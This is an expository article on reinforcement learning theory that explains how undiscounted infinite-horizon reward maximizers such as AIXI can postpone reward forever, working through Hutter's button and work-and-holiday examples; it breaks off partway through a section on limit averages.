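# Why agents that maximize undiscounted infinite reward can postpone it forever

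## Agents, rewards and the length of the future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which act, receive numerical rewards and try to collect as much reward as they can. Its theory usually gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without this discounting, and with a future that never ends, waiting can be at least as good as acting at every step, so an agent may wait forever and collect nothing. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) described this failure in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". It can affect even agents that know exactly how their world works and have unlimited computing power, because the problem lies in what "maximize" means when there is no last step. Researchers who study agents that reason by formal proof have found a similar problem, the procrastination paradox,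 in which each of an endless line of agents leaves a task to a successor it trusts.

### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In Hutter's chess illustration, each step is one move, and the reward is 1 at the end of a won game and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly, because almost every move gives a reward of 0.

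The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including those that never occur. The environment returns the observation and the reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a function that takes a history and an action and assigns a probability to each possible pair of observation and reward. This probability is $\mu(e_t \mid h a_t)$, where $e_t$ is the pair, $h$ is the history before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action.

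Much of the literature assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which only the current state and action affect what comes next. The general setting drops that assumption, so what the agent did at step 3 may decide its reward at step 3,000,000. Some of the worst cases of postponement use such delayed effects. The setting still limits the agent to finitely many actions and possible observations, and rewards normally lie between 0 and 1.

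### Planning backwards from a last step

Suppose that the agent counts rewards only up to a last step m, its horizon. It can then find its best plan by starting at the end. After step m nothing counts, so every history of length m has a remaining value of zero. At step m the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. At step m − 1 it already knows what each possible situation at step m is worth, so it picks the action with the highest sum of expected reward and expected later value. The calculation goes back in this way to step 1. If $V_k(h)$ stands for the best expected reward from step k to step m after history h, then

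$$V_{m+1}(h) = 0, \qquad V_k(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V_{k+1}(h a e)\,\bigr].$$

The maximum runs over actions, which the agent controls. The sum, an expectation, runs over observations and rewards, which it does not control.

A case with m = 2 shows why the two operations have to alternate in time order. At step 1 the agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a room where the best action gives 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Going right gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a red room, where a lever gives 1 and a pedal gives 0, or a blue room, where the lever gives 0 and the pedal gives 0.6. Working backwards from step 2, we find that the best action gives 1 in the red room and 0.6 in the blue room, so going right has an expected total of 0.8 and is the better choice. If the agent had to choose between the lever and the pedal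 before it saw the room's colour, going right would have an expected total of at most 0.5, and going left would be better.

With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must have the highest value. Hutter explicitly assumes a finite horizon m, mainly because the limit as m goes to infinity might not exist, and only secondarily for computability. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a fixed last step is also time-consistent: an agent that recalculates at step k has no reason to drop the plan it made at step 1. A horizon that always stays the same number of steps ahead of the agent is not time-consistent.

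### The informed agent and AIXI

Backward planning needs the true probabilities μ. The informed agent has them; Hutter's name for it is AIμ. One line holds its whole calculation, where "arg max" stands for the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \mu(e_k \ldots e_m \mid h\, a_k \ldots a_m).$$

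AIXI, or AIξ, does not know μ. It uses the same formula with a mixture ξ in the place of μ:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_k \ldots e_m \mid h\, a_k \ldots a_m),$$

$$\text{with} \quad \xi(e_1 \ldots e_k \mid a_1 \ldots a_k) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over all programs q that output exactly $e_1 \ldots e_k$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_k$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of q in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs once they conflict with the history. AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour that no computer can run, because it is incomputable.

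*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hutter gives an extreme example of two environments in which the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, with the actions swapped between them. The informed agent, which knows its environment, always chooses correctly. Any agent that starts without this knowledge will fail completely in one of the two. The informed agent is therefore the cleaner test case for studying postponement, because a bad result can't be due to missing knowledge.

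### Adding up rewards without a last step

Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. Usually nobody knows an agent's lifetime in advance, since people keep a system running for as long as they like what it does. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, remarks that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess. A horizon m that grows with the agent's age k, such as m = k², can lead to very poor policies, according to a footnote in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. An infinite horizon would remove the arbitrary number. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, wrote that one would ideally choose m = ∞, but that "several subtleties"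 prevent simply taking the limit.

An agent without a last step needs some way to turn an endless list of rewards into one number. Total reward is the plain sum

$$r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots$$

The limit average is the mean reward over the first m steps as m grows,

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m}\,(r_1 + \cdots + r_m),$$

where that limit exists. Discounted reward multiplies each reward by a weight before adding,

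$$\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \gamma_3 r_3 + \cdots, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \gamma_3 + \cdots < \infty.$$

The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some γ below 1. Four simple reward sequences show how differently the three measures behave.

| Rewards | Total reward | Limit average | Discounted reward (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | infinite | 1 | 9 |
| 1 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on | infinite | 1/2 | about 4.26 |
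| 1 at step 10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | about 0.35 |
| 1 at step 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | about 0.00003 |

Total reward cannot rank the top two rows because both sums grow without limit, although one sequence gives a reward twice as often as the other. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, describes this growth as the basic difficulty of undiscounted problems, and notes that total reward still makes sense when the problem keeps the sum bounded, such as when the agent has a goal it can reach with certainty. If rewards may be negative, the sum can also fail to settle. For the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The limit average ranks the top two rows correctly but gives the bottom two a value of 0, the same value it gives an agent that never receives any reward.

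The bottom two rows matter most for postponement. Total reward and limit average both assign the same value to a payment whether it arrives at step 10, step 100 or step one billion. Discounted reward assigns less value to later payments, which makes the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0.95, half the weight falls on the next 14 steps, and Hutter estimates that such an agent plans about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

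### Values that no policy reaches

The value of a policy is its expected total, average or discounted reward in a given environment. Some policy has the highest value when the horizon is finite, but an infinite horizon allows infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of values may have no maximum.

The numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, where the nth number is n/(n + 1), rise towards 1 and never reach it. Whichever one an agent picks, the next is larger, so the collection has no maximum. Its supremum, or least upper bound, is 1, the smallest number that no member exceeds. A maximum is a supremum that belongs to the collection.

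Now suppose that these numbers are the values of an agent's policies, one policy for each n. The optimal value is the supremum of the values of all policies, which here is 1. An optimal value is attained if some policy has exactly that value. None does here, so there is no best policy.

A near-optimal policy does exist, meaning one whose value is within a chosen margin ε of the optimal value. For ε = 0.01, policy number 100 is enough, since its value is 100/101, and for ε = 0.001, policy number 1,000 is enough. One has to choose the margin first, because no single policy in this collection satisfies every margin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also points out that a policy that is near-optimal at the start may not stay so. For example, a policy might forgo all the reward it could still get after an event that has a probability of one in a thousand. If values lie between 0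 and 1, this lowers the policy's value at the first step by at most 0.001, but once the event has happened, the policy may lose all of the remaining value.

When rewards are discounted and bounded, and there are finitely many actions and observations, Lattimore and Hutter prove that every environment has a policy whose value equals the supremum over all policies. Without discounting, they also need a condition on how much reward the environment still offers late in time.

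### Three readings of "maximize"

The most direct way to maximize reward over an infinite future is to calculate the infinite-horizon value of each policy and pick the policy with the highest value. If no policy attains the optimal value, the designer has to choose some ε and accept a policy whose value is within ε of optimal.

A designer can also plan over a finite horizon m and let m grow. For each m, backward planning yields a best action in the current situation. If that action stays the same from some m onwards, the limit policy takes it. If it keeps changing, say between even and odd m, Hutter's construction allows any action that is best for arbitrarily large m. With finitely many actions, at least one always qualifies, so such a policy always exists, but the construction doesn't evaluate the reward that the policy itself will collect.

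The finite calculations can also give misleading values. *On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014), which uses costs instead of rewards, has an example with finitely many states and actions in which one state has an optimal cost of −1 at every finite horizon and 0 over the infinite future. A loan produces the same pattern. Suppose the agent can borrow 1 once, at any step it chooses, and must repay 1 at the next step. For every finite horizon m, the best plan is to borrow at step m, so that the repayment falls outside the horizon, and this plan is worth 1. Over an infinite future, every policy is worth 0.

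Under the remaining reading, the agent chooses one step at a time. After each history it takes any value-preserving action, meaning one that leaves the best achievable value, including the reward just received, as high as before. With discounted reward, it doesn't matter which of these actions the agent picks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats tie-breaking as irrelevant, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) accepts for the same reason that its definition of AIXI fits more than one policy. Without discounting, however, an agent can take a value-preserving action at every step and still receive nothing, because the condition only requires that the reward remain achievable.

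The three readings agree in well-behaved cases. For example, if a game is certain to end by step 50, with no rewards afterwards, every horizon from 50 onwards gives the same values. The limit policy is then the best plan for m = 50, which also has the highest infinite-horizon value. An agent that has preserved the optimal value through step 50 has collected it, in expectation, because no rewards remain. Similarly, Hutter notes that in environments made up of independent episodes of limited length, such as successive chess games, the best action is the same for every horizon that reaches past the end of the current episode. Discounting, with bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations, makes the readings agree in every environment, because rewards far enough away carry almost no weight. Endless postponement becomes an issue when the readings disagree, which can happen with a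 single button whose reward grows a little each day the agent leaves it unpressed.

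## A button that always pays more tomorrow

Hutter gives the example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. At each step, an agent can wait (action a) or press a button (action b). It receives nothing until it first presses the button. If that happens at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and nothing afterwards. The reward is therefore 0 for first pressing at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3 and so on.

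| First press at step k | Reward | Shortfall from 1 | Extra reward for waiting one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 0.0001 |

The last column follows from

$$\frac{k}{k+1} - \frac{k-1}{k} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

which shrinks quickly but is never 0. The agent counts all rewards equally, however late they come, so waiting costs it nothing. It also knows exactly how the button works, and nothing in this environment is random.

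### The best step to press for each horizon

Suppose first that the agent counts rewards only up to step 3. At step 3, pressing gives 2/3 and waiting gives 0, so the agent should press if it hasn't already. At step 2, pressing gives 1/2, while waiting lets it collect 2/3 at step 3. At step 1, pressing gives 0, while waiting still lets it collect 2/3. The best plan is therefore to wait twice and press at step 3.

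The same calculation works for every horizon m. Let $V_k$ be the most the agent can still receive from step k onwards if it has not yet pressed. Then

$$V_{m+1} = 0, \qquad V_k = \max\left\{\frac{k-1}{k},\; V_{k+1}\right\} = \frac{m-1}{m} \quad \text{for every } k \le m.$$

The best time to press is therefore the last step that counts, k = m. This is true whether the agent maximizes the sum of the first m rewards or their mean, because dividing every total by m doesn't change which is largest.

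As the horizon m grows, the optimal action at any given step eventually becomes waiting. At step 10, pressing is optimal for a horizon of 10, but waiting is optimal for every horizon from 11 onwards. At step 1,000, waiting is optimal for every horizon from 1,001 onwards. The limit policy therefore never presses and receives 0, the lowest possible reward. The only other policy that receives 0 is pressing at step 1.

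The button's finite-horizon values are accurate, unlike those in the loan example, which were misleading because no policy could keep the borrowed money over an infinite future. An agent that follows the best plan for m = 100 receives 0.99, even if the future continues forever after step 100. As m increases, the reward from the best plan rises towards 1, but the policy that these plans approach earns nothing.

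### No policy is best

A policy's value depends only on when it first presses the button, if it ever does. Pressing at step k gives (k − 1)/k, and pressing at step k + 1 gives more. Never pressing gives 0. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy, and none attains the optimal value of 1.

Choosing the step at random does not help. If $p_k$ is the probability that the agent first presses at step k, its expected reward is

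$$\sum_{k} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{k} = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k \frac{p_k}{k}.$$

The probabilities add up to at most 1, and the last sum is positive unless the agent never presses. So the expected reward is always below 1.

Near-optimal policies are easy to find. Pressing at step k falls short of the optimal value by 1/k, so pressing at any step k ≥ 1/ε is within ε of optimal. To get within any margin smaller than 1, the agent must still press eventually, because always waiting falls short by 1.

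Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to utility functions, which assign a number to a whole history. They use the same button to warn that some utility functions have no optimal policy. They note that pressing one step later is always better, although the agent would certainly be wise to press eventually.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) derives the existence of an optimal policy from conditions that include discounting, which this example lacks. Those conditions also rule out infinitely many different rewards, which the button uses, but we can change the button to give a reward of 1 with probability (k − 1)/k and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards stay the same, only two rewards are possible, and there is still no optimal policy.

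### Choosing one step at a time

An agent that takes a value-preserving action at every step also fails. Suppose it has reached step k without pressing. It can still press as late as it likes, so the best achievable value is 1. If it presses now, it receives (k − 1)/k and nothing more. If it waits, it receives 0 now and the best achievable value remains 1:

$$V^*(\text{not yet pressed}) = \max\Bigl\{\underbrace{\tfrac{k-1}{k} + 0}_{\text{press}},\; \underbrace{0 + 1}_{\text{wait}}\Bigr\} = 1.$$

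Waiting is therefore the only value-preserving action at every step. At step 1,000,000, pressing the button yields a reward of 0.999999, but the rule forbids pressing because it would give up a millionth of the achievable value. Waiting and pressing are never tied, so a better way of breaking ties would not make the agent press the button.

The agent loses the reward only if it never presses the button, so no single step of waiting causes the loss. After a billion steps, it can still get a reward as close to 1 as it likes, just as it could at the start.

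### The jump at infinity

Two policies that agree for a very long time can have very different values. To make this precise, Lattimore and Hutter define a distance between policies. If T is the first time step at which two policies choose different actions after some history, the distance between them is $e^{-T}$. A policy that presses only at step 10 first differs from never pressing at step 10, so the distance is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy that presses only at step k and $\pi_\infty$ for the policy that never presses. As k grows,

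$$\pi_k \to \pi_\infty, \qquad V(\pi_k) = \frac{k-1}{k} \to 1, \qquad V(\pi_\infty) = 0.$$

The policies converge, action by action, to $\pi_\infty$, which never presses the button. Their values converge to 1, but the value of $\pi_\infty$ is 0, so the value is discontinuous at $\pi_\infty$.

This discontinuity allows the optimal value to go unattained. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the set of policies is compact under their distance, so every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. There is always a sequence of policies whose values rise to the optimal value. If values were continuous, the limit of its convergent subsequence would have the optimal value. With the button, that limit is the policy of never pressing, which does not have the optimal value.

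Wyeth and Hutter state the requirement in terms of histories. The utility is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among the histories that share its first n steps both converge to its own utility as n grows. For the history in which the agent waits forever, the lowest utility is always 0, because the agent may keep waiting, and the least upper bound is always 1, because it may still press arbitrarily late. With discounting, this gap would narrow to 0 as n grows, since rewards after step n would carry very little weight.

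Lattimore and Hutter's condition on undiscounted rewards is too weak to exclude the button. It requires the expected future reward under each policy to shrink to 0 over time. The button satisfies this because an agent that presses at step k gets nothing after that step, and an agent that never presses gets nothing at all. However, the condition doesn't require the future reward to become small by the same time for every policy. With the button it doesn't, since after n steps a policy that presses at step 2n still has its whole reward ahead of it. Their proof that an optimal policy exists relies on values being continuous, and without such a shared time they may not be. If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, the future reward does become small by the same time for every policy, so the proof works.

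### A button with no upper limit

A second button gives a reward of t if the agent first presses it at step t. The best plan for horizon m is again to press at step m, and the limit policy again never presses. Each extra step of waiting adds 1 to the reward, so here the benefit of delay doesn't shrink. Before the agent presses, the best achievable value is infinite. Pressing gives a finite reward, so waiting is again the only action that preserves this value.

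The designer can no longer use near-optimality to choose when the agent should press the button. Pressing at step 100 gives a reward of 100 and pressing at step one billion gives one billion, but the optimal value is infinite, so every step falls short of it by more than any finite margin ε.

Randomizing, on the other hand, has an effect that it lacks with the bounded button. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and presses at step $2^n$ if this takes n tosses. The expected reward is

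$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

This policy attains the optimal value, if we allow infinite expectations, and it presses the button at a finite step with probability 1. But once the coin lands heads, the agent knows that its plan will give only a finite reward, and it would prefer to toss again.

The bounded button is the more serious case because every policy has a well-defined total between 0 and 1, so infinite values can't explain the failure as they might for the unbounded button. In the planning problems that *Decision-Theoretic Planning* gives as an example of bounded total reward, the agent also collects the goal reward at most once, but every action subtracts from the total. Waiting to press Hutter's button subtracts nothing. If each step up to the press subtracted 0.01, waiting would stop being worthwhile at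 step 10, where one more step adds only about 0.009.

### Perfect patience and impatience

People also put things off, and one explanation is impatience. Lattimore and Hutter describe a common preference for $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, many of the same people would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists often use, can reproduce this reversal. In its simplest form, it divides a reward by one plus the delay in days. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. Once the thirty days have passed, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55.

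The same weights can make a person postpone a chore. Suppose the chore takes 10 units of effort on the day it is done and brings a benefit of 18 the day after. Doing it today is worth −10 + 18/2 = −1. Doing it tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 18/3 = 1, so the person decides to do it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, so the person puts the chore off again.

An agent with a short moving horizon also keeps postponing the button press. Hutter considers one that always looks at only the current step and the next. At step k, pressing now gives (k − 1)/k, while waiting and then pressing gives k/(k + 1), so it plans to press at the next step. But when that step comes, its horizon has moved one step further, so it waits again and never receives anything. Lattimore and Hutter call this the worst behaviour that time-inconsistent discounting can produce, though they think serious cases are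 rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

The undiscounted agent receives nothing for a different reason. It is perfectly patient, giving late rewards their full weight. The limit policy is to wait at every step from the beginning, and the agent follows it without changing its plan. The agent also correctly believes at every step that pressing later would pay more and that it will still be able to press later. Ordinary geometric discounting, a consistent form of impatience, would make it press after finitely many steps.

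However, the step-by-step calculation leaves out what the agent will actually do later. It assigns waiting a value of 1 because later actions could bring a reward arbitrarily close to 1, but the agent's actual later actions will bring 0. Lattimore and Hutter study agents that take their future choices into account. They treat the agent at each time step as a separate player and look for a policy that no player would want to abandon alone. For an agent with the two-step horizon, they find exactly two such policies, one that presses at odd steps and one that presses at even steps. The agent therefore presses by step 2 in their version of the button, which pays 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2.

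No deterministic policy passes this test for the perfectly patient agent. Suppose the policy has the agent press at infinitely many steps, if it hasn't pressed already. Then the player at any of those steps would do better to wait, because a later player will press for a larger reward. If the policy has the agent press at only finitely many steps, or at none, then any player after those steps gets nothing by waiting and would do better to press immediately.

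## Hutter's example of work and holidays

The button gives a reward only once, and it has no best policy. An agent can also postpone forever when rewards never run out and good policies are easy to find. Hutter's passage "Immortal agents are lazy" describes an agent that earns holidays by working. Each day the agent either works, which gives no reward, or rests, which gives a reward of 1 during a holiday and nothing otherwise. Any √l days of work in a row earn l days of holiday, so three days of work earn nine days of holiday and ten days earn 100.

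Hutter published the example in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He returned to the horizon problem in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

### The best plan for a fixed lifetime

Write 0 for work, 1 for rest and $a_k$ for the action on day k. Work always gives a reward of 0. For rest, the rule is

$$r_k = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad a_{k-l-\sqrt{l}} = \cdots = a_{k-l} = 0 \ \text{ for some } l, \qquad r_k = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

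In words, resting on day k earns a reward if a run of at least √l workdays ended l days earlier. (The formula counts both end points, so it requires one workday too many. Hutter's totals leave out the extra day, and it doesn't affect the argument.) After ten workdays in a row, the next 100 days are holiday whether the agent rests or not, so going back to work early wastes part of the holiday. Interrupting the work also reduces the holiday, because ten separate workdays earn only ten days of it.

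Suppose that the agent lives for m days and works on W of them. It can rest on at most m − W days. Its runs of work, of lengths $w_1, w_2$ and so on, earn at most $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots$ days of holiday. This sum is at most W², and it equals W² only if all the work falls in a single run. Therefore

$$\text{total reward} \;\le\; \min\{\,W^2,\; m - W\,\}.$$

As W increases, the first term rises and the second falls, so the bound is highest where the two are equal. Call this number of workdays s. Then s + s² = m, and an agent that works for s days and rests for the remaining s² days reaches the bound exactly. Solving for s gives

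$$s = \sqrt{m + \tfrac14} - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{total reward} = s^2 = m + \tfrac12 - \sqrt{m + \tfrac14}.$$

Hutter's 2000 paper gives the formula for s as the total reward, a slip that the later version corrects.

| Lifetime m | Workdays s | Best total reward | Reward from repeating 2 days' work and 4 days' rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 72 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,732 |
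| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 667,332 |

The last column shows a less patient agent that works for two days, rests for four and starts again. It collects a reward on four days out of every six, or about 2m/3 in total. For every lifetime in the table longer than six days, the patient plan is clearly better.

### Longer lives, later holidays

After s days of work, one more day of work lengthens the holiday by

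$$(s+1)^2 - s^2 = 2s + 1$$

days. The eleventh workday adds 21 days of holiday and the hundredth adds 199. With Hutter's button, each further step of waiting was worth less than the one before, but here each further day of work is worth more, provided that the agent lives long enough to use the extra holiday.

The best number of workdays is roughly the square root of the lifetime, so it grows without bound. After ten days of work, working an eleventh is best for every lifetime above 112 days. After 1,000 days, working another is best for every lifetime above about a million days. An agent following the limit policy therefore works every day and earns no reward, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

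An early holiday would reduce the agent's total only slightly. Suppose it has a lifetime of 10,100 days and has worked for ten. It could take its 100 days of holiday first, then work for 100 days and rest for the remaining 9,890. It would then have 9,990 days of holiday instead of 10,000. It loses 10 because the first ten workdays no longer count towards the 100-day run of work. Over a longer life the early holiday still reduces the total by at most 10, but an agent that maximizes its total over a finite horizon rejects it every time because any reduction makes it the worse option.

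Unlike the button, this environment has optimal policies. Repeating two days' work and four days' rest forever gives an infinite total reward, which no policy can beat. So does repeating one day's work and one day's rest, although it gives reward on a smaller share of days. Many simple policies are optimal for total reward, and an agent that evaluated whole policies over the infinite future could pick any of them. The zero reward comes from calculating the best action for each finite horizon and then letting the horizon grow.

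The environment is also harder to dismiss as badly behaved, because it is deterministic, has only two actions and two possible rewards, and offers no reward that keeps increasing forever. As the horizon m grows, the best value tends to infinity, which is the correct optimal value for the infinite future, so only the policy goes wrong in the limit, as in the button example.

### An action that exists for every infinite horizon

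The zero doesn't come from a badly defined limit, because Hutter's construction gives the limit policy an action at every step whenever there are finitely many actions. Let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the action that the agent would choose at step k if its horizon were m. For each m, collect the choices for that horizon and all longer ones:

$$A_k^{(m)} = \{\,a_k^{(m)},\, a_k^{(m+1)},\, a_k^{(m+2)}, \ldots\}.$$

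Raising m can only remove actions from this set, and it never leaves the set empty. A finite set can shrink only finitely often, so from some m onwards it stays the same. The actions that remain are

$$A_k^{(\infty)} = \bigcap_{m \ge k} A_k^{(m)},$$

and the agent with an infinite horizon may take any of them. Exactly one action remains if and only if the ordinary limit exists. With infinitely many actions the construction can fail. If the best action for horizon m were to name the number m, for example, each number would eventually drop out and none would remain.

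Hutter calls the result mathematically elegant, but it selects the wrong action in the work-and-holiday environment. Whenever the agent has only worked so far, work is a best action for every sufficiently long horizon.

Ties allow other behaviour. With a lifetime of 112 days, for instance, an agent can work for 11 days and rest for 101, or work for one day, rest for one, work for ten and rest for 100. Both plans earn 101. Similar ties occur at arbitrarily long lifetimes, so an agent that happened to break them the right way could alternate work and rest forever. Hutter suggests in a footnote choosing the lexicographically smallest option, which here is work, because work is coded as 0. Always favouring rest doesn't help either. With 111 days, an agent can spend the first day resting without pay and still earn the maximum of 100. This tie also recurs at arbitrarily long lifetimes, so an agent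 that always chose rest in a tie would never start working and would also earn 0.

### Does AIXI inherit the failure?

The argument so far concerns the informed agent, which knows the rule for holidays, whereas AIXI has to discover it. Hutter expects AIXI to try both actions for a while, learn the rule and then act like the informed agent, because the simplest programs that fit the history dominate its mixture ξ. In the 2000 paper, Hutter wrote without proof that with an infinite horizon AIXI "fails just as" the informed agent does. In the later version, he wrote that it "(probably) fails", again without proof.

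The 2000 paper adds that this is not a weakness of AIXI in particular, since no system can do better than the informed agent. That claim is true for a finite lifetime but not for the limit policy, under which the informed agent earns 0. Any agent that works one day and rests the next out of curiosity does better. AIXI may also collect some reward if, as Hutter expects, it tries both actions before settling on endless work.

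It is also unclear how much of the rule AIXI would learn. In the lecture slides for a 2024 textbook, Hutter gives a theorem that, with discounting or a bounded horizon, AIXI's estimate of future reward converges to the true value for the policy it follows. Its estimates for other policies need not converge, so the policy that looks best under ξ may not be the best one. An agent that has done nothing but work for years can predict very accurately that working tomorrow will bring no reward, but it may still be wrong about how much reward a holiday would bring.

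A more serious problem is that a very improbable program can still determine AIXI's decision. Suppose that AIXI has worked for ten days and is nearly certain of the true rule. Under that rule, resting now loses at most about 10 in total reward, however long the future. Suppose also that another program, with a probability of one in a million, fits the history but gives a reward of 1 every day forever if the agent rests today and nothing if it works. With a horizon of 100 million days, this program adds about 100 to the expected reward for resting, which is more than the 10 lost. An opposite program may reward work in the same way, and the balance between the two depends on their weights. Unless such effects cancel exactly, they outweigh the true rule once the horizon is long enough. So even if the simplest fitting programs dominate ξ, AIXI's choices may still differ from those of the informed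 agent.

Hutter raised a related objection in 2000. He had shown that ξ approximates the true environment well only when the agent's age is much greater than the number of steps it looks ahead, which is never the case with an infinite horizon. He supposed that AIXI's errors about the distant future would act like random disturbances, with less and less influence on its current action. The example of the unlikely program suggests the opposite, because the program's influence grows in proportion to the horizon.

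The weights depend on the programming language in which AIXI measures program length, and general optimality theorems don't remove this dependence. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so a policy of endless work is too. Balanced Pareto optimality is stricter, since it weighs gains in some environments against losses in others, but it depends on the choice of language. AIXI may well work forever in Hutter's example, but his argument doesn't prove it, and the answer could differ between languages.

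### The conjecture about separable environments

Hutter attributes the problem to the environment being "highly nonlocal in time". The reward for resting today can depend on work that ended s² days ago, and s has no upper limit. He conjectures that an infinite horizon gives correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments, where distant events interact less. He does not prove this, but thinks a proof would probably give interesting insights.

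Independent episodes, such as successive chess games, are the clearest case in favour of an infinite horizon, because in them the informed agent's best action is the same for every sufficiently long horizon. In the 2000 paper, Hutter argues that ξ should acquire this property as AIXI learns. An infinite horizon might then cause AIXI to make mistakes for only finitely many steps, which he considers acceptable.

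Beyond such cases, the conjecture depends on what "weakly separable" means. Hutter gives no strict definition and says that he uses the term in a qualitative sense. He lists several properties that would count, among them the following two:

- An environment is farsighted if the best action for horizon m settles on a fixed choice as m grows.
- AIXI can asymptotically learn an environment if the expected share of steps on which it chooses differently from the informed agent falls to zero.

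Neither farsightedness nor asymptotic learning excludes the work-and-holiday environment. Hutter says he will give an example of an environment that is not farsighted, and the only example he then discusses is work and holidays. But the best action at every step there settles on work, so the environment fits his definition of farsighted, and the limit policy still earns 0. Asymptotic learning measures AIXI against the informed agent, so if both worked forever, AIXI would count as having made no mistakes.

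A limit on memory would exclude the example. If the next observation and reward could depend only on the current action and a fixed number of recent steps, a holiday of unlimited length could not depend on work done long before. But this condition would not always stop the informed agent from postponing reward forever. Imagine a single reward of 1 that remains available until the agent takes it, with an observation each day that shows whether it is still there. For every horizon m, taking the reward today is as good as taking it on any later day up to m. If the agent resolves ties in favour of waiting, its limit policy never takes the reward. Hutter states his conjecture for AIXI, where other programs in the mixture would usually break such ties. For the informed agent, a correct version would need a condition on ties as well as on memory.

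A very long finite horizon avoids the zero but still allows a long delay. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would matter much, provided that it was large and simple to describe, and he suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ steps as an example. In his environment, the informed agent with that horizon would work for about $2^{32768}$ days, a number with 9,865 digits, before its first holiday. If its operators switched it off before then, it would have earned nothing. Doubling the horizon would lengthen the work by about 41 percent, so the choice of horizon still matters however large it is.

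Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as partly a sequel to Hutter's earlier book, covering two decades of progress since then. In the textbook's lecture slides, Hutter still lists an infinite horizon among the unsatisfactory ways of handling the future. He warns that the agent can indefinitely put off using what it has learned, because no finite period of exploration lowers its value. He weakens the old heading to "immortal agents can be lazy" and uses discounting to eliminate the horizon.

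## Averages over infinite time

In Hutter's example of work and holidays, total reward is infinite both for a life with four days of holiday in every six and for a life with one in every two. Their limit averages differ, at 2/3 and 1/2. The limit average is a common objective for systems that run without a natural end. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, recommends it for queues in traffic and communication networks. But the limit may not exist, rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect it, and there may be no policy that attains the best average.

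### Averages that never settle

Hutter gives a sequence of rewards whose average has no limit. It consists of a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the one before.

| Latest run | Steps so far | Total reward so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | about 0.714 |
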